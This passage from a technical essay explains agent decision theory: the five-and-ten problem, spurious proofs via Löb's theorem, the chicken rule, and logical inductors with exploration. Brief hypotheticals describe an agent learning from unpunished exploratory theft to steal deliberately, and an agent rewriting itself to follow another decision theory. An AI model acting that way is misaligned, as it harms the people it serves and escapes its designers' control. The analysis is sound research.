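    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
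        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it proves that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If its search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 pays more.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be the agent's proof system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and let □P mean "S proves P". Löb's theorem states that if S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then S can prove P itself. In symbols:

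if S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

S can also prove this fact about itself, which logicians write as □(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove, even though its users trust all its proofs. Suppose P is "0 = 1". If S proved that a proof of 0 = 1 would make it true, S would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

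The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is similar to the Liar sentence: "If L is provable, then P." The theorem's hypothesis is that S proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then S can also prove that L is provable, because S can check proofs.
2. L states that its own provability implies P. So if L is provable, S can combine the two facts and prove P. Hence □L → □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P. Hence □L → P.
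4. This is exactly what L states, so S has proved L.
5. S can therefore prove □L, and from □L → P it proves P.

Löb's theorem requires S to prove □P → P. The truth of that implication is not enough, since it is true whenever P has no proof. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* illustrates the difference with a puzzle. If (□P → P) → P were a truth of logic, every statement without a proof would be true, so 2 would equal 1 because nobody can prove that it does. To get a proof from Löb's theorem, the agent therefore needs to know enough about its own program to prove the implication.

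### Deriving the spurious proof

Let P be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0":

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

S can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x > y, so A() = 5.
3. The world program returns 5 when A() = 5, so U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. A() is not 10. The second half of P is therefore true, because its left side is false.
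5. So P is true. This establishes □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The step from "P is provable" to "A() = 5" uses the agent's knowledge of itself. S can derive this step only because it has the agent's source code, which specifies what the agent does with such a proof, and can prove that the search is long enough to find one. An agent with a time limit needs extra care, since a proof may exist but be too long to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for provers with limited resources.

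Every step is valid, and P is true. The sentence "A() = 10 → U() = 10" is also true, and S can prove it from the world program. The two sentences do not contradict each other, but together they imply that the agent does not take the $10. The agent mistakenly treats "A() = 10 → U() = 0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when it holds only because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer will not correct the error, because the agent can find the proof only once it has had enough time to think.

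In the malfunction example, a sceptic could ask where the agent got its strange belief about the better option. Here the agent starts with no strange beliefs, has correct source code for itself and the world, and makes no errors of logic.

### The chicken rule and the halting oracle

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy in April 2011, which he phrased as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. The rule became known as playing chicken with the universe, after the game where two drivers speed towards each other to see who will swerve.

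Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published a proof that an agent with this rule behaves well. He credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses it to find out whether S proves a sentence, since a program that searches for a proof stops exactly when there is one. The agent then works as follows:

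1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Suppose S proved that the agent does not take some action. The oracle would report this in step 1, and the agent would return an action that S had proved it does not take, so S would have proved something false. A sound system proves only true sentences, so a sound S never proves, of any action, that the agent does not take it. Slepnev first wrote that S would be "inconsistent", and corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected, because a consistent system can still prove a false sentence.

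Slepnev applied the agent to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's own code. A() = 1 means taking one box:

```
U():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    return box2 if A() = 1, otherwise box1 + box2
```

From this program, S can prove that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. If S also had a spurious proof that A() = 1 → U() = 42, it could prove that A() ≠ 1, because U() cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000. A sound S never proves that A() ≠ 1, so the agent finds only the genuine values and takes one box. It needs no record of the predictor's past successes, because it can read in the world program that its choice and the prediction are the same computation.

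The rule resembles Bob's habit of defying predictions, but here the designers use that habit to keep S from proving what the agent will do. Anyone who assumes that S is sound can still predict the agent's action by the argument above. That argument cannot be carried out in S, because S cannot prove its own soundness. In Levi's terms, the rule guarantees that every option remains a serious possibility relative to what S can prove.

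Slepnev's proof also covers a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. Participants in the discussion thought that agents with different programs would be moderately hard to handle, and said they did not know how to begin on games where the payoffs differed. In such games S may be unable to prove any utility for some action, in which case the agent gives up in step 2.

### Objections to the chicken rule

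Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. These are reasons to want something better, but they don't refute Slepnev's theorem.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule removes contradictory claims about an action without ensuring that the remaining claim is the right one. Suppose action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless S proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. A program that simply always took action 1 would get 10. Slepnev's agent would also get 10 by taking action 1, since a sound S never proves that it won't. Yet S can prove that A() = 1 → U() = 0:

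1. Suppose that this implication is provable, and that the agent takes action 1 all the same.
2. The agent cannot have chosen action 1 in step 3 of its program, where a proven utility of 0 loses to a proven utility of 5.
3. It must have taken action 1 in step 1, because S proved A() ≠ 1.
4. In that case the world pays 0, so the implication is true.
5. Provability therefore implies truth, and by Löb's theorem the implication is provable.

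The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. It evaluates action 1 by considering the circumstances in which it would take it, and S rules out all of these except the ones in which the chicken rule has fired. This repeats the malfunction example, with the chicken rule in place of the malfunction. A defender can reply that this world is unfair, because the outcome depends on what S can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Considering only fair worlds is a reasonable restriction, but it has to be stated, and worlds that contain other reasoners may not satisfy it.

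The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

### When the proof search has a limit

No real computer has a halting oracle, but an earlier version of the agent, from 2010, did without one by searching only for proofs up to a fixed length. If such an agent plays chicken and step 1 searches only proofs of up to N lines, Slepnev's argument shows that a sound S has no proof of A() ≠ a within that length. Longer proofs certainly exist, because the agent has a time limit and S can therefore work through its entire computation line by line and prove what it returns.

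Such an agent can still be safe if its designer chooses the limits well. Suppose the genuine proof of what an action leads to takes 10,000 lines, and combining it with a spurious proof takes another 100. A spurious proof of s lines would then yield a proof of A() ≠ a with s + 10,100 lines. If N is 1,000,000, s must be more than 989,900. The agent will find the genuine proof and avoid every spurious one if its search in step 2 stops between 10,000 and 989,900 lines. But to choose these limits, the designer has to know roughly how long the genuine proofs are, which depends on the world. Slepnev complained that the limit in the 2010 agent was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program alone.

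*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) studies a finite form of the rule, which aims only to keep a decision unpredictable within a given number of steps. Even this depends on the order in which a prover reaches its conclusions. Garrabrant explained why in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of part of *Embedded Agency*. With an oracle, every consequence of S's axioms is available at once, so the agent notices any argument that includes the step "I take 5". A prover that works in a haphazard order might never write down "I take 5" as a separate statement, but instead prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and complete the spurious argument from there.

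The same point applies to another objection to the chicken rule, which concerns an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. S might prove that the agent pictures only a 5, and also that it would have pictured a 10 if it had chosen 10. Assuming that the agent chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, so any payoff follows from that choice, even though S has proved nothing directly about the choice. The objection fails against an agent with an oracle, because the two facts together imply A() ≠ 10 and the chicken rule applies, but it may succeed against an agent that searches for a limited time.

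### Self-fulfilling spurious proofs

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In March 2012 Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, turned the point into a worked example. His agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q, and checks it before acting:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

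A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u  and  A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u:
        return a
    otherwise: decide in some other way
```

The agent accepts advice only if it comes with a valid proof that no other action does better. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the sentence "taking action 1 yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then passes that proof to the agent.

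If X is provable, Q finds the proof and the agent accepts it and takes action 1. The world then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because the agent took action 1. S can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true, and by Löb's theorem S proves X. Q finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

Nesov observed that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in its "motivated skepticism". Q rejects genuine arguments about which action is best and waits for the spurious one. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot safely act on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead it to take arbitrary actions.

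A chicken rule with a length limit would not protect this agent. Suppose the agent first searches for proofs of up to N lines that it avoids some action, and finds none. That search is finite, so S can verify its result by brute force. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and Q produces a proof of X that is too long for the agent's search to find. A chicken rule with an oracle would block the argument. S can prove that any action other than 1 yields 10, so a proof of X would also show that the agent takes no other action.

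### Ordering the proof search

The program for the five-and-ten problem treats the two notes differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and consider an agent that looks for proofs about both notes and takes the better one. This agent's choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that works directly from the world program is shorter than the one that uses Löb's theorem.

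Trying shorter proofs first works only while the world is simple. Slepnev adds a long computation to the branch of his world program that returns 10. The genuine proof that this branch is better must now work through the computation, but the spurious proof doesn't depend on the branch and stays about as short. The agent may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the right choice, but the agent might still choose it because of the spurious proof, so good behavior in tests would be poor evidence that the agent was reasoning well.

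A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested using proof length to define which implications are spurious. "If I do a, I get u" would be spurious if there were a shorter proof in S that the agent does not do a, or that it gets u in any case. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by altering the proof system to make some proofs longer than others.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case that needs no tampering. It is directed at a conjecture of Garrabrant's that proof length can identify the real consequences of an action. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But PA can reason as follows:

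1. Suppose A() = 1. Then PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, since the agent takes action 1 only in that case.
2. PA can check that proof and work out what the agent does with it, so PA also proves A() = 1.
3. PA therefore proves U() = 10, and with it that PA is consistent.
4. Only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and U() = 0.

This is a short proof that A() = 1 → U() = 0. If PA is consistent, it has no proof of any length that A() = 1 → U() = 10. The agent takes action 2, and preferring shorter proofs cannot help because there is no proof of the second statement to prefer. A chicken rule would not help either, because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1.

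For a simpler setting, Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the search order affects which payoff the agent accepts. The agent has an oracle and knows its own search order, and its payoff depends only on its action. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payoffs and accepts the first one that S can prove. This is always either the true payoff or the first one on the list. If S proves a false payoff as well as the true one, it also proves that the agent does not take the action. S can then prove every payoff for that action, so the agent accepts the first one on the list.

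Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that, in the five-and-ten problem with ties going to the $10, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries to prove for the $10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries to prove for the $5.

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Note taken | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 | Spurious proof that the $10 pays 0 |
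| 5 | 10 | $10 | Genuine proofs for both notes |
| 0 | 0 | $10 | Spurious proof that the $5 pays 0 |
| Above any possible payoff | Above any possible payoff | $10 | Genuine proofs for both notes |

An agent that starts with pessimistic guesses about both notes takes the right one, but for a bad reason. Starting with the true payoffs also works, but a designer who knew them would not need the agent. Benson-Tilsen proves that if the designer knows only which payoffs are possible, the only policy that guarantees the best action is to make the first guess for every action at least as high as any possible payoff.

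*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial from February 2015, recasts Slepnev's agent in provability logic, the branch of logic in which □ means "it is provable that". Agents in this style can do without a separate chicken step if they look for proofs of the best outcome first. This search order includes the chicken rule in another form. Suppose the agent first tries an impossibly high payoff for each action. If the proof system S proved that the agent does not take some action, S would also prove that taking it yields the impossible payoff. The agent would then take an action that S proved it does not take, which would make S unsound. Reordering the search therefore doesn't avoid the chicken rule for these agents, because the only order that always works has the rule built in.

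Benson-Tilsen's result applies to agents with access to their own search order. To prove that an agent will act on a spurious proof, S has to prove that the agent would find that proof before a genuine one. If S could always do this, the same method would prove both that the agent takes the $5 and that it takes the $10. Leaving the search order out of S might therefore block the spurious argument, but a program with access to its own source code normally has access to its search order too.

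### Adding randomness

If the agent has some chance of taking every action, S cannot prove that it avoids any of them. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader proposed assuming, only in the proofs, a small probability that the agent is replaced by a program that acts at random. The agent would then compare expected utilities conditional on each action.

Suppose the agent's program takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but random replacement of its action gives it a 1% chance of taking only one. The result depends on whether the same replacement affects the predictor's copy of the agent.

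| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One replacement affects both copies | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Each copy has its own replacement | $10,000 | $11,000 |

With separate replacements, the opaque box has a 1% chance of being full whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as in CDT. Taking one box is better if the replacement is shared. But Slepnev pointed out that the designer can share the replacement only by telling the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

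Uncertainty about other things does not protect an agent from the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Garrabrant also distinguishes being unsure of one's action from sometimes taking each action. An agent whose program never takes the $10 has no good reason to give that action a positive probability.

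A reader of *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas, therefore proposed an agent that really randomizes. It chooses a probability p of taking the $10, never exactly 0 or 1, and tries to prove how its expected payoff depends on p. Suppose it proved that taking the $10 pays 0, making its expected payoff 5 − 5p. It would then make p as small as possible, say ε, and expect 5 − 5ε. But taking the $10 pays 10, so its actual average would be 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof would make its conclusion false, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

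Garrabrant replied with a case in which twin agents with the same code each face the five-and-ten problem, and a checker gives both of them nothing if they choose differently. Each can therefore prove that they act alike, which makes the expected payoff 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking the $10. Each may also be able to prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, which makes the expected payoff 5 − 5p. If the program falls back on the $5 when it finds conflicting formulas, both twins take the $5, which completes the spurious argument.

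Gurkenglas answered that each twin has its own small chance of deviating, so neither can prove that they will always match. This is correct, but it does not make the agents choose well. If the twin takes the $5 nearly every time, taking the $10 nearly always pays nothing, even when the deviations are independent. Garrabrant himself suggested that an agent with two conflicting formulas should act so as to expose the conflict. He noted that this is very similar to the chicken rule, and that an agent with such a rule hardly needs the randomness. Agents that learn from exploration also benefit from observing what the rare action pays.

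### Reasoning about a substitute

People who ask what would happen if they took the $5 normally imagine someone just like themselves taking it, without asking why that person did so. An agent could similarly replace itself in the world program with a program that always returns 5, and then with one that always returns 10. In the five-and-ten problem, S proves that the world pays 5 to the first program and 10 to the second. This avoids spurious proofs because each program does take the action being considered, so the implication about it is never true merely because its left side is false.

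Benson-Tilsen grants that an agent could evaluate its options correctly in this way when its payoff depends only on its action. But the agent must know where to substitute the action. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, A() appears once as the prediction and once as the choice. An agent that replaces both finds that one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000, so it takes one. An agent that replaces only the choice finds that two boxes pay $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. This is an intervention on the action, and it leads the agent to take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

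In the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post, a reader called Dmytry argued that the substitution is easy because statements of Newcomb's problem already use the word "you" for whatever the predictor examines. Dmytry's agent could treat its output as an unknown variable wherever "you" appears, and ignore its own code. But a world program need not label the agent's copies, and might contain the predictor's copy in another programming language or mixed up with other computations. An agent that relies on substitution has to find the copy first, while Slepnev's agent can handle a disguised copy if S can prove that the disguised world program is equivalent to the plain one.

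Substitution can also fail if other agents read the agent's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might cooperate only with programs that would defect against a defector. If the agent evaluates cooperation by substituting a program that always cooperates, it will find that the opponent defects against that program. The agent may then defect, although the opponent would have cooperated with a version of it that chose to cooperate by reasoning.

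Nesov reached a similar conclusion about the chicken rule itself. He had hoped that the rule solved a long-standing problem, because it gives S a consistent account of what follows from every action. He then noticed that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that is opaque to S would achieve much the same result. That requires finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. Benson-Tilsen instead concluded from the difficulty of avoiding the chicken rule that agents might do better if they were not logically omniscient, and so could be uncertain about what their own programs will return.

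## Agents uncertain about their own output: logical induction and exploration from 2016

Proof-searching agents go wrong when their proofs about an action depend on their not taking it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead starts from a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or refuted. One such claim is "this program returns 5". The program may itself use these probabilities, so an agent can be uncertain about its own output.

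### Prices on sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Prices change from day to day while a slow deductive process announces theorems, for example by listing everything Peano arithmetic can prove in n characters by day n. Good prices should predict the theorems before the process announces them.

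A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. It must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at an exact threshold. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, polynomial time is not crucial to the definition.

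Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process announces the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked about $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader exploits a market if the possible values of its holdings, given the theorems announced so far, are bounded below but not above. This definition also covers sentences that never pay out. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, a trader can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, paying $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

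A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm gives the efficient traders limited budgets and combines them into one large trader. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which this trader's orders can earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total earnings never exceed $1. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

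The criterion implies many desirable properties. If a fast program generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof would take far longer than n days to find. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. But these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

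### What an inductor learns about itself

The prices are the output of a program, so the market can also price claims about its own prices. Suppose that every day it prices some sentence φₙ and also the claim that φₙ's price that day lies between a and b. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that:

- if φₙ's price is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the claim's price is above 1 − εₙ;
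- if φₙ's price is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, the claim's price is below εₙ.

The inductor therefore learns its own probabilities, except when they are extremely close to one of the limits, and this exception lets it avoid paradox. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". Traders profit by buying if the price is clearly below 80 cents, since the sentence is then true, and by selling if the price is clearly above. Their orders vary continuously with the price, so at some price in between they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

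The same result applies to Bob, who does something exactly when he hears that it is less than 50% likely. If an inductor published a price for each of his acts, the prices would converge to 50 cents. They would leave no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, even though Bob reads them and tries to prove them wrong.

An inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its expected value for a quantity approaches the expected value it predicts it will have on a later day, so it does not expect its estimate to move in a particular direction. Roughly speaking, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence φ a probability above 0.95, it gives φ at least 0.95 on that supposition. Self-referential sentences are again an exception. If φ means "my later probability for φ is below 0.5", then supposing that this probability will be exactly 0.5 makes φ false, so the inductor gives φ a probability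 near 0 on that supposition.

### A decision-maker that never learns about the $10

Logical induction is not a decision procedure, but it is easy to build one on top of it. On day n, the agent computes the expected payoff of each note, given that it takes that note, from the market's prices:

```
A(n):
    x = expected payoff on day n, given A(n) = 5
    y = expected payoff on day n, given A(n) = 10
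    if x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

This is EDT with logical uncertainty instead of logical omniscience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that the agent may take the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10, even though each note pays its face value.

The reason is how traders bet on conditional claims. Suppose the market's probability that the $10 note pays nothing, given that the agent takes it, is q. A trader who thinks q is too low can buy one share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" and sell q shares of "the agent takes the $10". The income from the sale exactly covers the purchase, so the bet costs nothing up front. If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains 1 − q if the agent gets nothing and loses q if the agent gets paid. If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither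 gains nor loses.

Garrabrant constructs an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth, enough to set the prices. This trader bets that the $5 note pays 5 if the agent takes it, and that the $10 note pays 0 if the agent takes that, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 is correct and its bet on the $10 is void, so it loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day. Better-informed traders can bet against it on very good terms, but they never collect because the agent never takes the $10. None of them exploits the market, so the market meets the logical induction criterion.

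A toy market with two traders shows how this works. Each trader assigns a probability to each note paying its face value, rather than nothing, if the agent takes it. In fact both notes always pay. Trader X assigns 0.9 to the $5 note and 0.1 to the $10 note, while trader Y assigns 0.6 and 0.9. The market's probability for each note is the average of theirs, weighted by wealth. When a note pays, each trader's wealth is multiplied by its own probability divided by the market's.

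| Round | Wealth of X and Y | Estimate for the $5 | Estimate for the $10 | Note taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 and 20.0 | 4.20 | 2.60 | $5 |
| 2 | 85.7 and 14.3 | 4.29 | 2.14 | $5 |
| 3 | 90.0 and 10.0 | 4.35 | 1.80 | $5 |
| 4 | 93.1 and 6.9 | 4.40 | 1.55 | $5 |

X is badly wrong about the $10, but it gains wealth because it is right about the $5, and that wealth also gives it more influence over the estimate for the $10. The market therefore gives more weight to the mistaken estimate without ever receiving evidence about the $10.

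Garrabrant showed only that some inductors behave this way. A reader asked whether a trader with most of the wealth was representative of the problem, and suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. This would not help, because a conditional bet pays out only if the agent takes the action, whatever probability the market assigns to it.

Slepnev commented on Garrabrant's post that the problem seems to come from approximating agents that have a halting oracle, not from those agents themselves. This particular example becomes easy if the inductor must respect everything already proved, since the payoffs follow directly from the world program. But inductors are meant for cases where the agent cannot prove the payoffs in time and has to generalize from experience, and in those cases the agent needs experience of the action it avoids.

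### What exploration repairs

Garrabrant considers an agent that explores whenever it is too sure that it won't take an action. If the market's probability that the agent takes the $5 is below some small number ε, the agent takes the $5, and the same rule applies to the $10. Otherwise it compares the two estimates as before. This is a probabilistic chicken rule that doesn't need a source of randomness. Once the $10 looks better, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the price of "the agent takes the $5" is below ε. That sentence behaves like the paradoxical one, so its price converges to ε, and the agent cannot predict which rounds will be exploratory.

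Demski and Garrabrant stress this unpredictability. If an agent knew it was not about to explore, it could treat ordinary rounds as a separate case, and what it had learned from exploring would not carry over to them.

Suppose that in round 4 of the toy market, exploration makes the agent take the $10. The note pays, which X thought unlikely, and the market changes quickly.

| Round | Wealth of X and Y | Estimate for the $5 | Estimate for the $10 | Note taken |
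|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.1 and 6.9 | 4.40 | 1.55 | $10, by exploration |
| 5 | 60.0 and 40.0 | 3.90 | 4.20 | $10 |
| 6 | 14.3 and 85.7 | 3.21 | 7.86 | $10 |

One exploratory act is enough here because X was so confident. In general it may take many such acts, but with exploration Garrabrant's agent converges to taking the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

Exploration can also help the agent in the malfunction example, which avoided the better option b because only a broken agent would take it. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of malfunctioning and otherwise explores b 1% of the time, it is working properly in about 91% of the cases where it takes b. The conditional expected utility of b is then about 9.1, well above the 5 it gets from a. But if it explores only 0.05% of the time, two thirds of those cases are malfunctions, the conditional expected utility of b is about 3.3, and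 the agent keeps avoiding it. So exploration has to be common enough to outweigh the other reasons the agent might take the action.

Exploration can be dangerous. An agent that faces 100 decisions, each with one fatal option that it takes 1% of the time, has a 37% chance of surviving them all. Garrabrant regards this danger as the obvious problem with exploration, but not the largest one.

### When exploration gives the wrong evidence

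An agent that explores can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and other parts of the world may respond differently in the two cases. Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent receives the note it takes, plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. The predictor is therefore the agent's own inductor. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are as follows.

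| Note the agent usually takes | Probability of taking the $5 | Payoff from the $5 | Payoff from the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| $10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent gets about $104 a round if it usually takes the $5, and about $11 if it usually takes the $10. But the market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the prediction is the same in exploratory rounds as in others. Whichever note the agent usually takes, it finds by exploring that the $10 is worth $5 more, so it learns to take the $10.

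An exploratory act is much like an intervention. It does not come from the agent's usual reasons, so it carries no information about anything else that depends on those reasons. The agent was built to follow EDT, but the data it collects lead it to the answer CDT would give.

The prediction depends on how often the agent explores. An agent that usually takes the $10 and explores at rate ε averages 10 + 95ε dollars, so exploring 20% of the time instead of 1% would raise its average from $10.95 to $29. It cannot discover this, because it compares the two notes within a round and never compares exploration rates.

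If the predictor could foresee each exploratory act, the agent would instead find that taking the $5 pays $105 and taking the $10 pays $10, and it would learn to take the $5. Whether exploration leads to the evidential or the causal answer therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee the exploratory acts.

Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent earns a high reward from them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up worse off. The agent never sees evidence that its own defections caused this.

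Demski and Garrabrant give a less abstract example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer judges character very well, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A rare, unpredictable theft may go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as an anomaly. If the agent concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and began to steal deliberately, it would not get the job. The opposite can also happen, as in the Troll Bridge problem of 2019, where the environment punishes an action only when the agent takes it for the wrong kind of reason.

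### What the agent would have done otherwise

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. The agent knows a random bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the predictor does not. The agent keeps whichever note it takes. If b = 1, it also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 note if b were 0.

An agent that takes the $5 when b = 0 and the $10 when b = 1 gets $5 in the first case and $110 in the second, an average of $57.50. But the agent decides after learning b. If b = 0, there is no reward for being predictable, so it takes the $10. If b = 1, its choice has no effect on what it would have done with b = 0, so it takes the $10 again, and its average is $10.

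Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoffs make honesty his best choice. When Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. Before the game she would want to commit to never showing her card, even though showing a low card is better once she has it.

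Updateless decision theory handles such cases by choosing a whole policy based on the agent's prior beliefs. A logical inductor has no suitable prior for this, because its early probabilities are crude guesses made before it has considered most of the possibilities. Garrabrant takes this obstacle seriously because an agent that foresees the problem would want to rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory.

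### Beliefs that make themselves true

The paradoxical sentence pushes its price towards a single value, but other sentences allow several. If the sentence is "the price of this sentence today is above 50 cents", a price near zero or near $1 would be correct. Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent's world-model to a map of a road still under construction. No map is accurate if the builders read it and set out to disprove it, but many different maps would be accurate if the builders followed them.

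Let p be an agent's probability for some event, and let f(p) be the event's actual chance when the agent believes p. The belief is accurate if p = f(p). Suppose a singer has a 20% chance of getting through a difficult passage if her confidence is below 40%, and a 90% chance if it is above 60%, with the chance rising steadily in between. Three beliefs are accurate: 20%, 48% and 90%. The lowest and highest are stable, but the middle one is unstable because a slight increase in her confidence raises her chance by more than that increase, which pushes her confidence up towards 90%.

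She cannot use evidence to choose among the stable beliefs, because each would be accurate if she held it. Alex Mennen's *When Wishful Thinking Works* (2018) concerns such cases, where an agent can reasonably settle on whichever accurate belief it would most like to hold. This differs from ordinary wishful thinking because the belief must be accurate. If the singer believed she was certain to succeed, she would be wrong, because her chance would still be only 90%.

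The five-and-ten problem has a similar structure, since an agent can be right about itself whether it expects to take the $5 or the $10. A logical inductor has no step that favors the $10, because its algorithm searches for prices at which traders cannot profit, whether or not those prices are good for the agent.

Choosing the best stable belief is a natural fix, but it requires the agent to know f. The singer has to know what her chances would be if she were more confident. An agent that has only ever taken the $5 doesn't know what would happen if it took the $10, so the proposal helps it choose among possibilities it already knows but not discover new ones.

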